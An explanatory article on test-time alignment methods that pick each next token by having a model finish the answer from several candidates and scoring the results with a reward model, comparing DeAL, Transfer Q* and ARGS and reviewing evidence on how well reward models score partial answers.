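# Scoring next-token candidates by generating full continuations: accuracy and cost

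## Why a score for a whole answer does not say which token to write next

Scoring next-token candidates by full continuations steers a language model as it writes. A language model produces text one small unit, or token, at a time. At each step, the method takes several possible next tokens, has a model write the rest of the answer after each one, and scores the finished answers with a second model, the reward model. It then uses the scores to choose which token to keep. Because the language model's parameters never change, researchers classify the method as "test-time alignment" or "guided decoding".

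A reward model can guide a frozen language model when retraining is impractical or impossible. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining a large model on human preferences is expensive, and that a developer who wants to serve users with conflicting preferences has to repeat the training for each set of preferences. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) notes that many companies give outsiders only partial access to their models, which rules out retraining. But most reward models score finished answers, and the language model has to choose each token long before the answer is finished.

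### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A token is a word or part of a word. The vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens that a model can produce, and its size, written |V|, is usually between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. The prefix s is the prompt x followed by the part of the answer already written. Given a prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws a token according to those probabilities (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. Ordinary generation never erases a token after appending it.

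A complete answer y of T tokens therefore has a probability that is a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Each factor depends only on text that already exists, so the model can compute it while generating the token at that step. A reward for the whole answer has no such factorisation, which causes most of the difficulty.

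### How a reward model learns to score answers

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. A person (or sometimes another language model) sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Developers then train a model r that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, by minimising this loss over the whole collection of pairs:

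$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function σ, defined as $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

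The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of those scores doesn't change it. A reward of 3 has meaning only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt, such as a reward of 1. Comparing candidate tokens requires only these differences.

The reward model is usually a converted language model. In the standard design, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. The same layer could return a number at every token, since the network computes an internal state at each one, but the training loss uses only the last number. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, observes that the earlier outputs end up as little more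 than noise. Most of the conventionally trained models in the study picked the better of two half-finished answers at a rate close to chance.

A model that gives one score to a complete answer is commonly called an "outcome reward model", though Xu and colleagues call it a "trajectory-level reward model". Lambert uses "outcome reward model" more narrowly, for a model that estimates after each token how likely the answer is to end up correct, and acknowledges that the literature uses the term in more than one way.

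### The usual goal, and its solution over whole answers

With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim would be to produce the answers with the highest reward. Practitioners almost always add a restraint. They take a frozen language model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and look for a new distribution over answers π that earns a high expected reward without moving far from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

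The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability there and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the output tends to narrow to a few high-scoring answers.

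This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows that this average equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side above, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is that distribution.

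The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If one answer scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory and reinforcement learning between 2005 and 2010, and remarks that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

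Z(x) is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly. That difficulty doesn't affect ranking finished answers, since Z(x) is the same for all of them, but it does affect writing one.

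### A small example

Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?", the reference model can give only three answers, and β = 1. The probabilities and rewards are invented.

| Complete answer | Reference probability | Reward r | Probability × exp(r) | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is prime. | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| No, it is even. | 0.30 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| No, it is 7 × 13. | 0.20 | 3 | 4.02 | 0.87 |

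The formula works well here, raising the probability of the correct answer with the correct reason from 20% to 87%. But the generator chooses one token at a time, not a whole row of the table. It first chooses between "Yes" and "No", to which the reference model gives 50% each. Adding up the last column for the answers that begin with "No" shows that "No" should have a probability of 89%. Calculating that figure requires the rewards of all three finished answers, and none of them exists when the generator chooses its first token. At that point, only the prompt and the one-word fragment "No" are available to score, and the reward model never learned to give such a fragment a meaningful score.

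A reference model that is worse at arithmetic might almost always follow "No" with the bad reason, giving 49% to "No, it is even" and 1% to the factorisation. Every complete answer keeps its old reward and "No" is still the right verdict, but the probability of "No" under π* drops from 89% to 43%, below that of "Yes". The worth of a token therefore depends on what the model is likely to write afterwards, not only on the token and the prefix.

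*Sampling for Quality* (2026) gives the exact rule for the next token, which contains a sum over every possible continuation. The sum can be done by hand when there are three possible answers, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and twenty tokens left to write, there are 10<sup>100</sup> continuations.

### Decisions with a delayed reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has a standard way of setting this up. The prefix s is the current state. The available actions are the tokens of the vocabulary. Choosing a token z leads to exactly one new state, the old prefix with z at its end, so there is no chance involved apart from the choice of tokens itself. Chakraborty and colleagues and, more recently, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both define the reward for a single step in the same way:

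$$R(s, z) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } z \text{ is the end-of-sequence token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where y is the answer that z completes. In the example, the token "No" earns zero whether the factorisation or the nonsense about even numbers follows it. Every other token before the end earns zero too, and then the whole reward of 3 or −1 arrives at once. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) draws the plain consequence, that the choice of an individual token receives no feedback of its own.

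The preference loss above avoids the sequence altogether by treating the entire answer as a single action with a single payoff. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that developers fit the reward as if an answer were one choice, but then run reinforcement learning on it token by token. They also show that only half of the objective, the learned reward, is not divided among the tokens. It is a single value added at the final step. The KL penalty depends on log-probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty splits into one term per token that the software can compute immediately.

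Training can work with only whole-answer scores. A developer updating a model's parameters collects rewards for many answers to many prompts, and can credit each answer's reward equally to all of its tokens. Useful tokens appear more often in good answers than in bad ones, and with enough data this difference becomes detectable. Steering a frozen model doesn't allow this averaging, because it requires choosing the next token immediately, for one prompt and one prefix.

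### Ways around the problem

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model writes N complete answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer is returned. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it on summaries as an alternative to reinforcement learning and described the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". The reward model was trained to score finished answers, and this method never uses it to score individual tokens.

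Best-of-N cannot intervene while an answer is being written. It selects among answers that the reference model wrote unaided, so the model must first produce a good one by chance. With the original numbers in the example, at least one of four samples contains the factorisation 59% of the time. With the weaker reference model, this falls to 4%, and reaching a 50% chance takes 69 samples. Token scores are useful because a method that could recognise a promising token early would not need to wait for the model to produce a whole good answer by chance.

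Xu and colleagues categorize earlier ways to get next-token scores from a whole-answer reward model, and their own method adds another. The approach that takes the least computation applies the reward model directly to the unfinished text, although *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) notes that these models learn to score entire responses. Another approach trains a new model to predict a score for the next token directly, which moves computation from generation to training. The third leaves the reward model unchanged and has a model complete the answer from each candidate token, then gives the candidate the score of the finished text.

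## The procedure for one token, step by step

To choose one token, the model completes the answer once from each candidate, and the software then discards nearly all of the generated text. Suppose a user asks how to remove red wine from a carpet and the answer is still empty, so the prefix s is only the prompt. The steps below show one decision, using invented probabilities and scores.

1. The reference model computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and the software keeps the k most probable as a shortlist. With k = 3, these might be "Use" (0.6), "Blot" (0.3) and "First" (0.1).
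2. The software makes three copies of the prefix and appends a different candidate to each.
3. A continuation model, usually the reference model itself, writes on from each copy. After "Use" it recommends a carpet cleaner and stops. After "Blot" it explains how to soak up the wine with a cloth. After "First" it gives the same advice as an ordered series of steps and adds a warning to test the detergent on a hidden corner.
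4. The outcome reward model reads the prompt with each of the three answers and returns 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4.
5. A selection rule combines each score with the candidate's probability from step 1 and chooses one token.
6. The software appends that token to the prefix, deletes all three rollouts and goes back to step 1. It stops once the chosen token is the end-of-sequence token.

The procedure uses a shortlist because the vocabulary is so large. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, put it at about 30,000 tokens and judged that no practical search could examine them all. But a token outside the shortlist can never be chosen, however good the answer it would have led to. In one of their tests, the system had to produce very short summaries but the prompt didn't mention the length limit, and often none of the five candidates at each step would have led to a good short summary.

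The procedure deletes the winning rollout after taking its first token, even though the rollout is a finished answer with a high score. Keeping the whole rollout would turn the method into best-of-N sampling with a different first token forced on each sample. The continuation model wrote everything after the first token without guidance, so a new comparison at the next position may find a better token than the one it used there. The same step is standard in older search methods. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) describes a lookahead procedure that finds the best sequence of upcoming tokens, selects the first and discards the others. That procedure measures quality only by the text's probability.

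The two selection rules below use the reference model's probabilities as well as the candidates' scores, instead of just taking the candidate with the best score. They do this because very improbable tokens tend to lead to text that the reward model scores unreliably. The KL penalty exists for much the same reason.

### DeAL: the highest total wins

Write h(z) for the score of the text that begins with the prefix and candidate z. DeAL adds this score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the logarithm of the text's probability so far, and takes the candidate with the highest total. When the system is extending a single prefix, the earlier tokens contribute the same amount to every candidate's total, so only the probability of the new token matters:

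$$z_{\text{chosen}} = \arg\max_{z}\; \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s) + \lambda\, h(z)\big]$$

```
DeAL, one token
settings: k = 10 or 5, L = 32, weight λ

shortlist = the k most probable tokens after s
for each z in shortlist:
    text = s + z + up to L more tokens, always the most probable one
    h[z] = score of text
    total[z] = log P(z | s) + λ · h[z]
append to s the z with the highest total
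```

Greedy lookahead takes the most probable token at every position of the rollout. This makes the rollout deterministic, so a second one from the same candidate would be identical. Huang and colleagues mention beam search and random sampling as alternatives, but choose greedy lookahead to limit computation.

The settings in the pseudocode come from two tasks whose answers a short program can check. The system used k = 10 for writing a sentence that contains three to five given keywords, and k = 5 for summarising a news article in at most ten words. The keyword score is all or nothing, so if none of the ten lookaheads contains every keyword, all the scores are zero and the rule falls back on the reference model's most probable token.

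No short program can check helpfulness or harmlessness, so Huang and colleagues used reward models as h for these. They trained three on human comparisons of answers: one on the harmlessness data, one on the helpfulness data and one on both. All three started from OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The main model they steered, MPT-7B-Instruct, has about seven billion. They also tried a weighted sum of the two specialised scores as h, which lets a user change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining.

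Under DeAL's rule, if the reference model writes every rollout greedily to the end, the winning rollout's score never falls from one position to the next. After a candidate wins, the most probable next token is the one that followed it in its rollout, and completing the answer from that token reproduces the same text with the same score. Every other token is less probable, so it can win only if its rollout scores higher. One of the rollouts at the first position is the answer the reference model would have written greedily on its own, so the final answer scores at least as high as that one.

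This guarantee applies to the reward model's score, which may not match what a reader would prefer. It also depends on full rollouts. If each lookahead stops after 32 tokens, the lookahead for the next token reaches one token further into the text, and that extra token can lower the score.

### Transfer Q\*: a weighted draw

Transfer Q\*, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, turns the same two ingredients into probabilities and draws the next token at random:

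$$\pi(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{BL}}(z \mid s)\; e^{\,h(z)/\alpha}$$

α works like β in the formula for whole answers. The smaller α is, the more the score counts. The subscript BL stands for the "baseline" model, used here in place of the reference model.

```
Transfer Q*, one token
settings: k = 10, α = 1, one rollout per candidate

shortlist = the top k tokens after s, according to the baseline model
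for each z in shortlist:
    text = s + z + a continuation drawn from the baseline model
    h[z] = r(text)
    weight[z] = P_baseline(z | s) · exp(h[z] / α)
divide every weight by the sum of the weights
draw one z with these probabilities and append it to s
```

The baseline is a language model already trained on human preferences. In one set-up it was Zephyr-7B-α, a version of the open model Mistral-7B tuned with direct preference optimization. The baseline supplies the shortlist, the probabilities and the rollouts, because a token's score is meant to reflect how a well-aligned model would finish the answer. Transfer Q\* updates no parameters itself, but it needs such a model, and the compute used to train that model isn't counted in the compute for decoding.

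The available baseline may have been trained for a different reward from the one the user wants. For this case, Chakraborty and colleagues have a second version of the algorithm, which multiplies each rollout's score by the rollout's probability under a model tuned to the desired reward, divided by its probability under the baseline. This gives more weight to rollouts that the baseline produces less often than the tuned model would.

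The default settings have some experimental support. When the researchers varied k and α in the Zephyr set-up, k = 10 with α = 1 gave the most diverse and coherent answers. They measured coherence by the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, and diversity by counting repeated phrases, so neither score measures whether an answer is correct.

### The three candidates under both rules

Here are the carpet candidates again, with the same probabilities and scores given to each rule.

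| Candidate | Probability | Score h | DeAL total, λ = 1 | DeAL total, λ = 3 | Transfer Q\* weight, α = 1 | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0.733 | 0.375 |
| "Blot" | 0.3 | 1.0 | **−0.20** | 1.80 | 0.815 | 0.417 |
| "First" | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.90 | **1.90** | 0.406 | 0.208 |

At λ = 1, DeAL picks "Blot", whose total is log 0.3 + 1.0 = −0.20, just ahead of log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 for "Use". At λ = 3, it picks "First", the candidate with the highest score. "Use" wins when λ is below about 0.87, and "First" wins when λ is above about 2.75. The reference model assigns "Blot" three times the probability of "First", so "First", whose score is 0.4 points higher, beats "Blot" only when λ × 0.4 exceeds log 3.

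Transfer Q\* at α = 1 also favours "Blot", but only slightly. "Use" has by far the worst rollout, yet the scores only lower its chance of selection from 60% to 37.5%. With α = 1/3, its chance falls to 8%, and "First" becomes the most likely choice at 48%.

The logarithm of a Transfer Q\* weight is the log-probability plus h/α, which equals DeAL's total when λ = 1/α. With that setting and the same shortlist, probabilities and scores, the two rules rank the candidates identically. DeAL always picks the top-ranked candidate, while Transfer Q\* draws one at random, usually from near the top. The random draw produces varied answers to the same prompt but sometimes picks a token whose rollout scored badly.

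Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change either rule's choice, but both rules depend on the scores' scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ or halving α. A setting such as α = 1 therefore can't be reused with another reward model without checking how widely that model's scores spread.

### From required keywords to learned rewards

Adding a lookahead score to a log-probability predates reward-guided decoding. DeAL took the idea from constrained text generation, where the task is to write fluent text that contains certain words. The closest earlier method is *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022), which was built for this task. It is named after A\*, a classic algorithm for finding the best path through a network. A\* ranks each partial path by its score so far plus an estimate of what the rest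 will add. In text generation, the partial path is the prefix followed by a candidate token.

In the example that Lu and colleagues use to explain the method, the sentence still has to include "snow". The language model assigns a higher probability to "summer" as the next word than to "winter". But a lookahead of a few tokens shows that "snow" is much more probable after "winter" than after "summer", so the method chooses "winter".

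The lookahead doesn't have to contain the word "snow" for this to work. The model's next-token probabilities already include one for the missing keyword, and the software reads it off at each position of the lookahead. It keeps the highest value and adds its logarithm, times a weight, to the candidate's total. If "snow" peaks at 20% after "winter" and at 1% after "summer", the logarithms differ by 3.0. With a weight of 1, that would outweigh a lead of almost twenty to one for "summer". (These percentages are invented.)

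The method also differs from DeAL's experiments by using beam search, which keeps several prefixes at once. Lu and colleagues compared greedy lookahead with versions that explore several continuations from each candidate. The results were similar, and greedy lookahead was the fastest.

DeAL's keyword test uses the same dataset, CommonGen, and the same kind of total. Replacing the keyword term with a learned reward model keeps the formula but changes what the lookahead has to do. A keyword lookahead can stop as soon as "snow" appears, because the word will stay in the sentence. But the last sentence of an answer can change whether the answer is helpful or harmless, which is why Huang and colleagues look ahead.

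The keyword term takes almost no extra computation because the language model produces the keyword probabilities as it generates the lookahead, whereas a reward model is a second network that has to read every rollout. Once all the keywords are in place, the keyword term stops affecting the output, and the language model alone determines the rest of the sentence. A reward model gives different scores to almost any two texts, so its scores, including any mistakes in them, influence every choice up to the last token. Checking whether a text contains the word "snow" doesn't introduce such mistakes.

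### How full the continuations are

Published systems often cut their rollouts short instead of generating a full continuation, and some stop very early. Lu and colleagues found that greedy lookahead worked best at about five to seven tokens and got worse beyond that, probably because forecasts further ahead were less accurate. *AdaDec* (2025), a method for generating program code, looks ahead five tokens and scores them by their average log-probability, without a reward model. It keeps the lookahead short on the grounds that code depends strongly on nearby context.

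DeAL's 32-token lookahead can produce a full continuation or a small fragment, depending on the task. In the news summaries, 32 tokens covered about eleven words and the final punctuation mark, so a lookahead from the first word could reach the end of a ten-word summary. In a 300-token answer, the same lookahead from the first token would leave almost nine-tenths unwritten, and the reward model would still be scoring an unfinished answer, though a longer one.

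As defined, Transfer Q\* comes closer to the ideal because the baseline model writes the whole remaining answer for every candidate. It is less clear how long those answers were in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues report limits of 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the generated text, but several of the sample answers they print, from their own method and others, break off in the middle of a list or program after roughly a hundred words or fewer. This would fit a 128-token limit on the answer, with the two numbers accidentally swapped, but they may have shortened the samples for print. The README for their released code doesn't give a rollout length.

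## Why finished continuations are scored more reliably than fragments

It would take less compute to skip the rollouts, append each candidate to the prefix and score that fragment with the reward model. The main objection is that developers train outcome reward models only on complete answers, so training never constrains the scores of fragments. How much this matters depends on where the fragment ends and how the scores will be used.

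### ARGS: scoring the fragment directly

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took this shortcut. ARGS stands for "Alignment as Reward-Guided Search", and its rule is DeAL's without the lookahead:

$$z_{\text{chosen}} = \arg\max_{z}\; \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s) + \lambda\, r(s + z)\big]$$

The reward model reads only the prompt, the text so far and one more token. A second version of ARGS uses the same totals to sample the token at random.

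The main test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people marked the more helpful or harmless of two answers. The reference model was LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred answers. With k = 10 and λ = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. But the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the output, and the percentage depends on where zero falls on that model's scale.

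In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding 64% of the time, and at least as good as two common random sampling methods 54% and 55% of the time. These figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so it may have only matched the sampling methods. Some improvements are still easy to see. When a user who had already listed the jobs they wanted asked for interview advice, the reply from greedy decoding asked what kind of work they would like. The ARGS reply suggested rehearsing answers and preparing questions for the employer.

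ARGS is also fast. With one 2.7-billion-parameter model, it took only 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. Researchers still compare other methods with it, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

### How a correct ranking can leave fragment scores undetermined

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward model trained on complete answers is not guaranteed to score fragments reliably. It shows that such a model can fit the preference data on complete answers and still give a fragment any score.

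A small version of the carpet example shows why. Suppose an answer begins with "Blot" or "Use", and each of these tokens has two possible endings. Three reward models, A, B and C, agree about all four complete answers but not about the fragments. (The scores are invented.)

| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blot with a damp cloth. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blot with bleach. | −1 | −1 | −1 |
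| Use a carpet cleaner. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use a wire brush. | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| "Blot" (fragment) | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| "Use" (fragment) | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The four answers form six pairs. If people prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, the average preference loss is 0.14 for all three models. The loss doesn't include fragment scores, so more comparisons of complete answers wouldn't show which model scores fragments best.

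Suppose ARGS chooses the first token with λ = 1, and the reference model gives "Use" a probability of 0.6 and "Blot" 0.4. With model A, ARGS picks "Blot". With model B, the scores cancel out, so it picks "Use", the more probable token. With model C, it also picks "Use", and would do so even if "Blot" were a hundred times more probable than "Use".

Rolling out each candidate to a finished answer removes the disagreement between the three models. If the reference model's most probable endings are "with a damp cloth" and "a carpet cleaner", all three models score the finished answers 2 and 1, respectively, so DeAL's rule picks "Blot" every time.

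The proof by Rashid and colleagues writes each answer's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. If each ending counts as one unit, the tree has six unknown contributions, two for the first tokens and four for the endings, but the complete answers supply only four equations. Adding five points to "Blot" and subtracting five from both of its endings leaves every equation true, so the equations don't determine the contribution of "Blot". In the paper's example, the reward is zero until the last token, as in model B. ARGS would then follow only the reference model's preferences until the final token.

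The proof shows what could happen, but real reward models may behave better. It treats each fragment's score as a number that can take any value, whereas a real reward model is a neural network that applies the same parameters to fragments and complete answers. Some of what it learned about complete answers should therefore carry over to fragments, though how much has to be measured.

### What the measurements found

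Nikulkov ran the broadest test, training conventional reward models from seven base models on a public set of 80,000 comparisons, with a tenth held back for testing. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, first at the last token and then at the halfway token. The last column gives the typical (root mean square) change in score from one token to the next.

| Base model | Accuracy at last token | Accuracy halfway | Change per token, in points |
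|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.0 |

When Nikulkov changed the training so that the intermediate scores also had to predict the final score, the largest model's halfway accuracy rose to 88.9% (guessing would give 50%). The low halfway figures therefore don't mean that half an answer contains too little information.

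The changes in score from token to token are also a problem for a method like ARGS. At λ = 1, a three-point difference in score outweighs a twenty-to-one difference in probability. Nikulkov measured these changes along single answers, not between rival candidates at the same position, but if the candidates' scores vary as much, the choice would often depend on noise.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at much shorter fragments. They cut both answers in each HH-RLHF pair after the same number of tokens. The start of the preferred answer scored higher in 57% of pairs when cut after 5 tokens and in 60% when cut after 50.

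They were testing for "score consistency", which requires that whenever one complete answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a reward model with this property would lead a token-by-token search to the highest-scoring answer. But the requirement is often too strict to be useful. In the carpet tree, the best answer begins with "Blot", so "Blot" must score at least as high as "Use". But "Use a carpet cleaner" beats "Blot with bleach", so "Use" must also score at least as high as "Blot". The two fragments therefore have to tie, which gives the search no basis for choosing between them.

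Part of the low agreement also comes from the fragments themselves. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the same fragments in place of humans. These judges' preferences matched the labels on the complete answers less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens, and less than 65% after 50. The reward models agreed with the judges on more than 65% of fragments at every length. It is often impossible to tell from the first few words whether an answer will turn out well, and better training on fragments can't fully solve that.

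Rashid and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with people's on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten complete. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, from shortest to longest. With so few pairs at each length, and fewer still after the researchers removed ties, the three lower figures are too uncertain to compare with each other. The drop from 80% is consistent with Nikulkov's much larger test.

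### Evidence that fragment scores are informative

Other studies report a strong relationship between early and final scores. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents a method built on it. Speculative Rejection begins like best-of-N, but with far more answers than the processor's memory could hold if all of them were finished. Each time memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished answers and the software drops a fixed fraction of them, lowest scores first. Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to reach a reward similar to that of Speculative Rejection on one.

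In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to a single prompt, and a reward model based on Mistral-7B scored them after 256 tokens and again once they were complete. The two sets of scores correlated substantially. Dropping every answer that scored lower at token 256 than the one with the highest final score would have kept that top answer and saved about 85% of the tokens. Nobody could know that threshold in advance, so 85% is an upper limit for this example. Tests on 100 further prompts also showed a positive relationship between partial and final scores.

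*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) also reports a positive correlation between the rewards of partial and complete answers, and its method relies on that correlation. The language model writes several versions of the next block of tokens, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. For helpful and harmless answers, the scorer was a reward model with about 300 million parameters, trained on human preferences. When Llama-3.1-8B answered HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the method's answers to unguided ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for best-of-N answers with the same compute budget.

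*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of an answer's first 100 tokens and the score of the full answer, for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This probably overstates how useful the early scores are. Answers shorter than 100 tokens were compared with themselves, which raises the correlation. The figure also seems to pool answers to many prompts. If some prompts lead to high scores whatever the answer, pooling raises the correlation without making early scores any better for choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

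These results are hard to reconcile with Nikulkov's near-chance accuracy, and no study has tested the possible explanations side by side. The comparisons differ in difficulty. Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for help stealing from a bank account, where one answer opens with a refusal and another starts to explain how hackers work. A reward model can separate those within a sentence, while two competent answers to a harmless question may differ only in a detail near the end. How the score is read may also matter. Nikulkov took the output at the middle token of an answer, with no end-of-sequence token after it. Software that submits a fragment as a finished answer may add such a token, which would make the input more like the training data.

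Even the high correlations don't show whether ARGS chooses good tokens. They come from separately written passages that may differ in every sentence, whereas ARGS compares fragments that are identical except for their last token. A score that reliably separates a refusal from hacking advice may not help choose between "Blot" and "Use". Speculative Rejection can also drop some good answers without much harm because it starts with so many, but a bad token chosen by ARGS stays in the only answer being written.

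### When a rollout should add little

A fragment is easier to score when it ends at a natural boundary. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that cutting at an arbitrary token can leave an incomplete word, which lowers the score of a fragment that may be better than its rivals. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* instead cuts the text where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token. It found that these fragments were scored almost as accurately as complete answers on HH-RLHF. Fixed-length fragments were scored less accurately.

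A passage that ends with a full sentence looks like a short complete answer, and the reward model was trained on many of those. A method that chooses among whole sentences can therefore use an ordinary reward model with some confidence, and full rollouts should improve its choices less. Rollouts help most with token-by-token selection, which usually stops in the middle of a sentence.

Rollouts should also matter less as an answer nears its end, partly because the fragment is almost complete and partly because the result may already be settled. *PS-PPO* (2026) tested the second reason directly by cutting Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to competition mathematics problems at the halfway and three-quarter points and generating 32 new endings from each cut. Among the solutions that were originally correct, 16.9% had a success rate below 80% from the halfway point, and 7.1% did from the three-quarter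 point. In the rest, most rollouts would end in the same correct answer whichever of the usual tokens came next, so the candidates' scores would differ little. Mathematics problems have a single answer, though, and the tone or safety of a reply can still change in its last sentence.

Fragment scores are least reliable at the beginning of an answer, where good choices may also matter most. Quamar and colleagues compared three ways of dividing a fixed number of samples among the blocks of an answer. Using more samples on the early blocks worked best, followed by an even split, and then by using more on the later blocks.

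### What finishing the text cannot repair

A rollout gives the reward model the kind of text it was trained on, but the model still makes mistakes on complete answers. The reward model that guided ARGS matched the human label on 74.58% of held-out pairs. Accuracy can be lower on unfamiliar data. Reward models that Nikulkov trained on two other datasets matched the HH-RLHF labels on only 62% and 58% of complete answers, which is about the accuracy Xie and colleagues found for short fragments.

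Choosing the highest score among many candidates makes these errors worse. Suppose ten candidates lead to equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The winning score will then be about 1.5 points too high on average, or about 2.5 points with 100 candidates. Rollouts from the same prefix tend to resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and a single choice inflates the score less. But the procedure makes a new choice at every token, and if the reward model consistently overrates some feature, such as length or a confident tone, each choice can push the text further towards it.

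Best-of-N scores only complete answers, so it shows the effect of reward-model errors without fragments. Xie and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 64 answers to each prompt. Selecting with the original reward model gave an average reward of 3.50, and GPT-4 judged the selected answers at least as good as the unguided ones 70% of the time. Selecting with a retrained scorer lowered the average reward to 3.24 but raised that share to 75%. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with 64 answers, though with 16 answers the original reward model did slightly better on both measures.

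*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also describes a way to search for such errors deliberately. The method trains a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write answers people would reject, and then steers it towards high rewards. The resulting answers score well despite being bad, which exposes faults in the reward model. An ordinary reference model proposes bad answers less often, which gives some protection against these faults.

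The log-probability term in DeAL, Transfer Q\* and ARGS helps preserve that protection, but it does not guard against a fluent, probable answer that the reward model overrates.

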